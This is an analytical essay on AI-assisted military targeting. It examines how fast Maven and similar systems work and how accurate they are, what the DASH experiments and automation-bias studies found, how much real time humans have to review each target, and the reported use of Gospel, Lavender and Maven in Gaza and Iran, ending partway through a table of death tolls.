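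Air forces can't use dynamic targeting for everything, because only a few aircraft wait on alert. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope that software will shorten the 72-hour cycle instead. Writing about ammunition supply, they note that staffs could use the time saved to respond faster or to review plans for longer. They warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate how many people and how much time good judgment still requires. If faster computer scheduling cuts the cycle to 24 hours, staffs will have less time to reconsider decisions unless someone deliberately protects that time.

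### How much Palantir's platform can automate

*Special Report*, written by Rozouvan for the defense publisher Janes, describes a much shorter chain of decisions, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. Customers can automate parts of the platform behind Maven so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved target information and passed it on using a phone or tablet.

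In Palantir's aircraft example, the message travels over Link 16, a military radio network for exchanging data, and the pilot confirms the engagement just by releasing the missile. This was presented in the conversation as an automated strike "that works".

The operator and the pilot both still act in this example, but how much the pilot can check depends on what the cockpit shows. A pilot with a clear picture of the supposed launcher might notice that it is a tractor. If the cockpit shows only a symbol at the coordinates in the message, the pilot can confirm that the aircraft is in range and the weapon is ready, but has to trust the operator about what is there.

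Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defense lead, told Janes that a human stays in the loop but the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military", which decides how far to automate targeting within legal limits. Rozouvan also reports that some European armed forces are ahead of others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. Most of this is Palantir describing its own product, so it is better evidence of what the platform can do than of how any force uses it in war.

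British ministers are considering how few human steps to allow. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes Al Carns, the armed forces minister, as saying that there must always be a human in the loop but also that forces need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". Defense against a drone swarm is the obvious case for removing the human. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives a hypothetical example in which several drones get past a warship on their way to an island base, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat. A large enough swarm could arrive before the deciders could confirm it. But an automatic mode built for that emergency would also be available at other times, so somebody has to decide in advance who may turn it on, against what, and for how long.

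### Fourteen minutes per target

CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people in exercises. Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift and share 1,000 targets:

- Time available: 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes.
- Time per target: 14,400 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes.

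Those 14 minutes have to cover the label, validation, the no-strike list, the damage estimate, legal advice, the choice of weapon and the authorization, which leaves about two minutes for each step with no breaks. If only one of the 20 is a lawyer and she has to see every target, she has 43 seconds for each.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a real air campaign with the staff of an Army exercise. Central Command probably had far more than 20 people working on targets. The calculation also assumes that all the checking took place on the day of the strikes, whereas many of the targets had been on file for years. According to the Bloomberg investigation, staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in a matter of days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Other assumptions give very different results:

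| Assumption | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 1,000 targets, one day | 14 |
| The same, but two people check each target separately | 7 each |
| 20 reviewers, 1,000 targets, five days | 72 |
| 200 reviewers, 1,000 targets, one day | 144 |
| 20 reviewers, 433 targets a day (the first month's average) | 33 |

Staff can spend more time on some targets than others. With 240 staff hours for 1,000 targets, they could spend 5 minutes on each of 900 routine targets and 99 minutes on each of the other 100. Five minutes may be plenty for a launcher alone in a desert and visible on live video. The danger is that targets are sorted wrongly, since a school mistakenly recorded as a military base would be treated as routine and get only five minutes of review.

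### A veto or a formality?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". On this view, the approving officer has a real veto. The system can't go ahead without her, the log records her decision, and she answers for the result. She may also have better information than officers who worked from printouts. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigor or the quality of judgment. Less clerical work could also leave more time for thinking.

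Critics reply that a person can have a veto but no practical way to use it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In a headquarters with that aim, a reviewer who rejects a target has to justify the decision and delays the queue, but she faces no immediate consequence for approving one. UK Defence Journal describes a paper from the British think tank RUSI that warns against goals for hitting a set number of targets in a set time, because they risk "excising" human judgment. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants,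 also give grounds for concern.

Both views could be true of the same headquarters, one on a quiet Tuesday and the other on the first night of a war. Records could settle much of the disagreement. Palantir's target board logs decisions, so some of the data may already exist. An inspector would want to know:

- how often reviewers reject a target, at which check and for what reason
- how long each case takes, and whether doubtful cases take longer than easy ones
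- whether reviewers open the images and reports before they approve
- whether they can consult a source that the software didn't use
- how often they pick something other than the top-ranked weapon
- what happens after a rejection, including whether the same target comes back unchanged to a different officer
- how all these figures change when the pace rises

The rejection rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 30 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. A staff that rejects 30 nominations, 24 of them correctly, has the same 3% rejection rate as a staff that rejects 30 at random and catches about one of the wrong ones. A low rate could also mean that earlier checks had removed most of the bad nominations.

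A better test is to plant known errors among the nominations in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Armed forces don't appear to have published rejection rates, review times or results from such tests for Maven. Even good exercise results would need checking against wartime logs, because reviewers who know that some nominations are planted errors have a reason to look harder.

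## How good are the recommendations, and do people catch the wrong ones?

The best-known result for targeting software compares staff numbers. About 20 people using Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly matched a targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. There is much less public evidence on how often the software is right, and even less on whether people notice when it is wrong.

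### Twenty people and two thousand

According to Probasco's 2024 study of the corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the corps showed that it could match the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The study makes this comparison in two sentences, without an endnote. It focuses on how soldiers and companies built Maven and deliberately leaves out operational details. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise.

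Probasco doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets handled per day, minutes per target or something else. The study gives no figure for how often either cell identified its targets correctly, or for civilian harm, which the exercises could hardly have measured because the units were firing at practice targets.

It is also unclear who the 2,000 were. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the U.S. Air Force's statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the entire air operations center on March 21, 2003, up from 672 before the war. The "more than two thousand" therefore probably covers the whole center, not just one cell. The center ran a campaign of more than 41,000 flights, including tankers and transports. In 30 days, aircraft flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, or about 28 a day in total. If the figure does cover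 the whole center, the comparison is between the 20 people in the corps's targeting cell and the full staff of an air war headquarters. A fairer count for Maven would add the people outside the cell who collected the imagery, maintained the software and planned the flights.

The claim has also changed as people repeated it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and credit an analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, while CSIS ties it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed "to accurately target". But Probasco compared staff numbers, not times, and didn't report accuracy.

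Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, has described a smaller reduction in staff. He said on a podcast that staff using Maven could plan something as large as the Iraq War with a tenth as many people, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site summarizing an investigation by The Economist. One-tenth and one-hundredth could both be right if they describe different work. Neither figure measures whether the smaller staff chose better or worse targets.

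### How accurate is Maven's detection?

The published accuracy figures are old. In December 2017, about a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with roughly 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In tests described in 2024 press reports, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps.

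The early trials used video from small drones, whereas the corps mostly searched satellite images, in which a vehicle may be only a few pixels long, so the difference in results doesn't mean the software got worse.

Maven's accuracy also depends on conditions, but accounts conflict about how well it works in deserts. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, writes that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. Other coverage reports that the training data is mostly desert scenes and that the success rate drops everywhere else. Both accounts could be true of different models or deserts, but a commander couldn't use either to predict how well Maven will work in a particular place.

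These figures also come without a definition of "accuracy". A score of 60% could mean that the detector finds 60% of the tanks, that 60% of the boxes it labels "tank" contain one, or that it picks the right class 60% of the time when shown a tank. As the launcher example showed, a detector can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

A detector that is less accurate than an analyst can still be very useful because it can process every image. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly across a large set of images, and analysts have time to examine 5% of the images (an invented figure). If they find 84% of the vehicles in those images, they find 42. A detector that finds 60% of the vehicles across all the images finds 600, though it misses the other 400 and analysts have to remove its false detections.

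More recent public figures are about speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency runs Maven's computer vision, said the delay between an object appearing and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80% (Defense One, 2025). He partly credited continuous work on the models' accuracy and efficiency. But a shorter delay doesn't show that accuracy improved, since wrong detections also arrive sooner. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since Probasco's assessment, but cites no accuracy rate.

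The military probably has better numbers than these. According to Probasco, the program hired a company called MORSE to continuously test and evaluate the software. Some soldiers were dismissive at first, and one said, "This s--- don't work". Later, operators disabled particular algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped.

Operators can prevent a whole series of bad nominations by turning off a failing detector, but only if they notice the failure. They will soon notice if it starts flagging haystacks, but they may not notice if it stops finding launchers, because all they would see is fewer detections.

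### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on effector pairing comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of events in Las Vegas that each last about two weeks. At each event, software teams work with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight, to build small tools for one type of decision. The Air Force then compares how crews perform in simulated combat with and without the tools.

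DASH 1, an Air Force sprint in April 2025, covered a step close to target nomination, in which crews work out which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews made decisions seven times faster with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the error rate was the same, the software also produced about three times as many invalid solutions.

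All the crews worked without the software first and then used it in similar scenarios, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have checked this by having half the crews start with the software.

In the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2, an experiment that tested effector pairing, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made a recommendation in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without it. Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem.

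At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 17 hours to check those 6,000 solutions. In practice she would look at the top few, so the value of the other options depends on how well the software ranks them.

The Department of War describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It also mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, and 30% of the recommendations were invalid as delivered. A developer can quickly fix an error with a single cause, but until then it affects every crew using the tool.

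Major General Robert Claude, an American officer, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that people came up with three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software came up with ten in roughly eight seconds, which the outlet calculates is 400 times faster. But some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle errors, such as not allowing for the type of sensor a weapon needs in certain weather.

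Subtle errors are worse than absurd ones because reviewers are more likely to miss them. Anyone would stop a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but only someone who knows the weapon and has seen the forecast will notice that the weapon's sensor can't see through the cloud.

These figures probably come from DASH 2. Claude named that experiment, DASH 3 was still under way when he spoke, and his eight seconds fits the official "less than ten seconds" for DASH 2. There is some doubt because he spoke of "courses of action", which were officially the subject of DASH 3, but he was probably using the term loosely for a combination of aircraft, weapon and target.

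The two accounts of DASH 2 mostly agree, because people also make plans that don't work, so software can make mistakes and still be as accurate as they are. But Breaking Defense writes that Claude expected later versions to bring the error rate "back down", which suggests that it had risen since DASH 1. According to the official account, the software was as accurate as people in both DASH 1 and DASH 2. Neither account gives an error rate for people in DASH 2, so readers can't tell which is right.

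### Ninety-seven percent and forty-eight percent

In the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators tested software that builds whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

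| Event | Task | People alone | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Working out which actions are open | No time published | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | On par with people; some options not viable |
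| DASH 3, September 2025 | Building courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best system 97% viable; people 48% |

The 97% is the best system's score, but the 48% seems to describe people in general. Henley gives no average for the software and no score for the best human crew. Seven teams competed, so the winner would score above the average even if luck explained some of the differences.

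The low human score also needs explaining, because air forces would have noticed if more than half of their trained operators' plans were unworkable in real operations. The crews may have been short of time or unused to this kind of planning, or the judges may have applied a strict checklist. A checklist would give software a big advantage, because it can check every plan against every fuel and timing limit.

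None of the official accounts states who judged the plans, how many judges there were, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, but the Department of War doesn't say the wing decided which options were valid. Blind judging would matter because the organizers had a stake in the result and the developers had spent two weeks learning what operators wanted.

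DASH 3 was also a weak test of the kind of error Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A program that chose the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions might have lost few points or none.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the American operators, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. In military slang, an 80% solution is a plan good enough to work from, so her remark doesn't contradict the 97%, but it does suggest that a plan could count as viable and still need work. Nguyen was skeptical at first, and her trust grew as she used the tools. More trust is good if the tools deserve it, but the published results don't show whether operators also got better at rejecting bad plans.

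The later experiments have added little on accuracy. In May 2026 the Air Force used one workflow for identifying objects, matching weapons to them and building courses of action. One battle manager said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The data analysis was unfinished when DefenseScoop reported on the event in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). An accuracy figure would be especially useful for a combined workflow, because a mislabeled object goes straight into the matching tool. Another DASH event yielded data on operators' workload but no published error rate (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, 2026).

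Software can match weapons to targets much faster than people, and in simulations it seems to be about as accurate, or better. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". This check only helps if the person notices the bad plans.

### Trusting software too much or too little

A reviewer can make two opposite mistakes. With automation bias, she accepts wrong advice from a machine. Psychologists divide this into errors of commission, such as approving a tractor that the software has labeled a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher because no alert appeared. With algorithm aversion, she rejects the machine's advice in favor of her own judgment, even when the machine is more reliable.

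Aversion to automation can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. One plausible reason is that checking seems pointless after 200 correct answers in a row. People may therefore review a pairing tool that is 97% accurate less carefully than one that is 70% accurate, even though the more accurate tool may need more careful review.

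In the largest relevant experiment, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. Automation bias varied with people's AI background in a way that resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

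### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 students taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for very little course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

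Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they saw ten more for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In some rounds, participants got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

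To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used the five easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
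| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The two sets of rates for following wrong advice differ because the researchers divided by different numbers of rounds. The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians seem to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those in which the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences such as age and sex, and they better measure how often wrong advice changed people's minds. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

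Kahn and colleagues also give two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. In their summary tables, cadets switched in 14% of rounds and civilians in 23%, but in the text the rates are 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which probably comes from different denominators again. Excluding the rounds without advice wouldn't account for it, because they were only about a ninth of the total. The comparison between the groups holds in both sets, with cadets switching roughly 0.6 times as often as civilians. However, neither 6.5% nor 14% is reliable as the rate at which cadets changed their answers.

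### Rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues label the 44.4% and 45.1% "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is probably too strong. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If cadets had truly rejected its advice in 229 of those (44.4% of all rounds), they would have disagreed with correct advice almost every time, yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. In most of the 229 rounds, cadets must have already had the right answer and kept it.

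The real rejection rate depends on how often people's first answers were wrong, which the paper doesn't give for these rounds. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets would have disagreed with correct advice about 59 times and rejected it about 30 times, or half the time. Civilians would have disagreed about 382 times and rejected it about 304 times, or 80%. So the groups could differ greatly even though their published rates are nearly identical. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

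### How many wrong answers got through?

The automation-bias rate, which counts people who had the right answer and gave it up, leaves out people who were wrong to begin with and then got the same answer from the AI, although their final answers were just as wrong.

The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people missed wrong recommendations. If 23% of cadets' first answers were wrong, as in practice, and wrong advice changed the answer in another 8% of rounds, cadets ended up wrong in about 31% of the rounds with wrong advice. For civilians the figure is about 66% (48% plus 18%). The true figures may be higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. In both groups, most of these errors probably happened because people had misidentified the aircraft themselves, so teaching aircraft recognition may prevent more of them than warning people about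 automation bias.

The civilians' practice score of 52% is hardly better than a coin toss. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been sensible. But the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

### Does training explain the cadets' result?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. This is plausible, because cadets knew more about AI and were less convinced that it is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, only being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice; AI background and attitudes to AI did not.

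The two groups differed in other ways. The cadets attended a selective American academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The civilians took the test in 2022, mostly before chatbots became widely used, and the cadets took it in 2025. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give it to some cadets and not others.

Cadets paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser. According to the rates in the text, they switched after 8.5% of advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% of advice from one still in testing. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4% respectively. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

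Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is a good habit. In the experiment, though, the "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the other, so cadets who trusted the label were relying on something unrelated to the quality of the advice. Officers could face a milder version of this problem with a detector that developers tested thoroughly in Europe but the force uses in a desert.

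### From aircraft pictures to strike approvals

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and no comparable published test of serving officers seems to have followed. Paul Lushenko has surveyed cadets and run an experiment on trust in AI within the US military, but that work measured attitudes rather than whether people catch errors. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with sergeants, other services and mid-career officers, who differ from cadets in age and experience and may be more or less prone to automation bias.

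Rank could also matter because a captain who rejects a target may be contradicting an analyst and delaying a general, whereas a cadet who disagreed with the AI wasn't contradicting anyone in particular.

The experiment was also short, with participants taking a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey, so it didn't test how well people check recommendations late in a long night shift or after hundreds of targets in a day. Participants had nothing at stake except course credit worth 0.1% of the available points. An officer choosing real targets might check more carefully for fear of killing civilians, or less carefully for fear of letting a launcher escape.

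The cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice. In software like Maven, the analyst usually sees the box and the label first, so she has no earlier answer of her own to defend. Wrong advice might therefore influence her more than it influenced the cadets. A headquarters could hide the label until the analyst has entered her own, as in the experiment, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

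The advice was also wrong about half the time, which would be a very poor record for a fielded system. Reviewers of a much better system would rarely see errors, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people are likely to miss rare errors. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Those errors may be the bigger problem with a detector that misses 40% of vehicles.

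The largest difference is that an officer who approves a strike accepts many claims at once, most of which she can't check by looking at a picture. In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything people needed to answer one question, friend or enemy. An officer might identify the launcher correctly and still approve the strike based on a casualty estimate that is far too low. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case an officer could approve a bad target just by following orders.

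## What is known of their use in Gaza and Iran?

The Israeli military has used AI to propose targets in Gaza since at least 2021, and the United States used the Maven Smart System throughout its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Both governments have published strike totals, but not how many of the targets they struck came from software or how many of its proposals people rejected. Most of what outsiders know about the software's role therefore comes from officials' remarks and anonymous insiders.

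### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender scores people. The Israeli military wrote on its website in November 2023 that Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and makes recommendations, which an analyst compares with his own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli site Ynet that Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, and that the military attacked half of them. He said analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. He compared a wartime day with a peacetime year, so some of the difference would have appeared without any software.

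Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and, early in the war, marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then let officers use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

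According to the officers, a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. Since the armed groups have no women fighters, a reviewer could catch a woman whom Lavender had wrongly marked, but this check couldn't identify a wrongly marked man. Even if half of the wrong names were women's, removing them all would raise the share of correct names only from 90% to about 95%.

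The 90% accuracy figure applies only to the list that staff sampled. The officers said the threshold changed, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. A lower threshold adds the people with the weakest evidence against them, so the longer list was probably less accurate than the sample, though nobody has published by how much.

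The officers also described how the army paired targets with weapons. A companion program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a man marked as a target entered his home, and the army often bombed him there at night. For junior militants, the army preferred unguided bombs because it considered guided ones too expensive to use on unimportant people. Commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior militant commander.

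Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had left. A house with ten prewar residents in a half-empty neighborhood was counted as holding five people. This method can be right on average but wrong for nearly every house, because one family may have fled while the family next door took in fifteen relatives.

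### The Israeli denial and later reporting

The Israeli military told The Guardian, which had received the officers' testimony before publication, that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

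A week later, The Guardian reported on a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described software that starts from known members of a group and finds the rest, and said the military had used it in 2021 to find Hamas missile-squad commanders. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial. He also said that people made the decisions, which doesn't contradict what the military says about review.

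The +972 and Guardian articles rest on the same six witnesses, so they count as one piece of evidence. The New York Times conducted its own interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials for an investigation published in December 2024. It found that on October 7, 2023, the military gave mid-ranking officers authority to approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives each. It also found that the military used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days, then turned to AI on a vast scale to find more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods remained lawful. Also in December 2024, The Washington Post reported that the military had at times relaxed its requirements for corroborating a Lavender match.

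In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 named militants, which listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead in May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had counted some 53,000 deaths by that month. The military disputed the figures. A database of that size makes a list of 37,000 plausible, but the figures don't measure Lavender's accuracy, because many of the people who died were near a target and not on any list.

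Later reporting supports the claims about civilian casualty limits and heavy reliance on AI fairly well, and the claim about the size of the list indirectly. The 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend on a few officers' memories, and practice may have differed a lot between units.

### Strike rates in four wars

Israeli figures make a rough before-and-after comparison possible. The Iranian total is from a White House accounting that Klare reports.

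| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day | AI systems reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 51 | 98 to 118 | None |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | Gospel, an early people-finding tool |
| Gaza, first weeks from October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | Gospel, Lavender |
| Iran, first weeks from February 2026 | More than 13,000 | 38 | More than 342 | Maven |

The Israeli military began using Gospel between the first and second wars, and the daily rate rose only modestly. The rate tripled between the second and third wars, though the military had Gospel in both. Better software and wider use of Lavender may explain part of that increase, but Israel also changed its war aims, its rules on civilian deaths and the number of bombs it was willing to drop over the same period. The comparison is crude because the 2014 war included ceasefires and a "target" can be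 anything from a tunnel shaft to an apartment block.

The kind of strike also changed. Officers who spoke to Abraham said the army had previously bombed homes only to kill senior militants, because tracking and vetting each person took so much work. Once software supplied names and addresses automatically, the army could also bomb the homes of the lowest-ranking militants. The software's contribution seems clearer here than in the totals, though commanders still had to decide that killing a junior militant justified killing his neighbors.

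Gaza's health authorities counted nearly 15,000 dead by the truce of late November 2023, and outsiders can't break that number down by how each target was nominated. Reporters have connected only a few strikes to a particular AI tool, including the October 31, 2023, attack on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The New York Times reported in 2025 that an audio tool had estimated his location from his phone calls. The tool didn't nominate him, because Israel already considered him a target. Airwars counted more than 125 civilians killed in the strike.

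### Maven in the Iran campaign

American officials have said more about Maven's use in Iran than Israeli officials have said about Lavender. Klare, drawing on a talk by Stanley and other official statements, reports that staff used Maven to identify targets and choose weapons to use against them, and that it also proposed angles of attack. Commanders could ask for target lists by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders. After a strike, the software could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

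Cooper, the American commander, said that people always made the final decision on what to shoot, and no public record contradicts him. His statement is about who has authority and doesn't cover how carefully officers used it.

After more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the force averaged roughly 320 a day for the next 37 days. This assumes it took 38 days to reach the total of 13,000, as the White House says. O'Connor puts that total at the one-month mark, which would make the pace faster, but the White House figure is more direct. The total includes over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 in the industrial base. Together these make up about 38% of the total and are mostly the kind of target that intelligence agencies keep files on in peacetime.

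The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare sites in Iran, including the school in Minab. According to Airwars, Cooper denied that an American munition was involved at any of the other 38 sites.

Other disputed strikes involve different possible failures. A UN fact-finding mission counted 22 civilians killed in Lamerd on the first day by an explosion over a sports complex and a residential area. The mission attributes the explosion to American missiles that scatter tungsten pellets. Central Command denies responsibility. If the mission is right, an investigator would want to examine the pairing, because that weapon spreads its effect over an area. In Kuhestak on September 1, five people died at a wedding. A letter from House members released by Rep. Crow's office (2026) cites a Washington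 Post report that six American weapons were aimed at a nearby communications complex and one missed. A better detector would not have helped there, but a damage estimate that allowed for a miss might have.

US officials have confirmed a link between Maven and a civilian death in an earlier strike. Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of American strikes in Iraq in early 2024. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't establish that Maven made a mistake, because the strike may have hit a correctly identified target while al-Rawi was nearby.

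### A tenfold increase over what?

According to CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what American forces could have managed before Maven. That implies an earlier capacity of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS gives no year, command or source for it.

That is low for a major American air war. The U.S. Air Force's statistical summary of the 2003 invasion of Iraq records 19,898 aimpoints struck in about 30 days, or 663 a day. An aimpoint is a single spot for a weapon to hit, and a large target can have several. Even if each target had five aimpoints, the 2003 force would have averaged 133 targets a day. The opening day of the Iran campaign was about 7.5 times that average, and the campaign's daily average was about 2.6 times as high. At two aimpoints per target, the two campaigns' averages are almost equal.

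The claim might be true of something narrower, such as how many targets a fixed number of staff can prepare in a day. The 20-person cell at the XVIII Airborne Corps suggests that Maven saves much labor. The unnamed official quoted in Manson's book also gave a tenfold figure, but it was for the effect of computer vision on targeting speed, and neither claim confirms the other. A force that prepares targets ten times faster also needs enough aircraft and missiles to strike ten times as many.

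### How many people died at Minab?

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces and a main target of the campaign. Missiles hit the school late in the morning of February 28. Teachers had just announced that the school was closing because of the war, and parents told reporters they had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

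Published death tolls differ:

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
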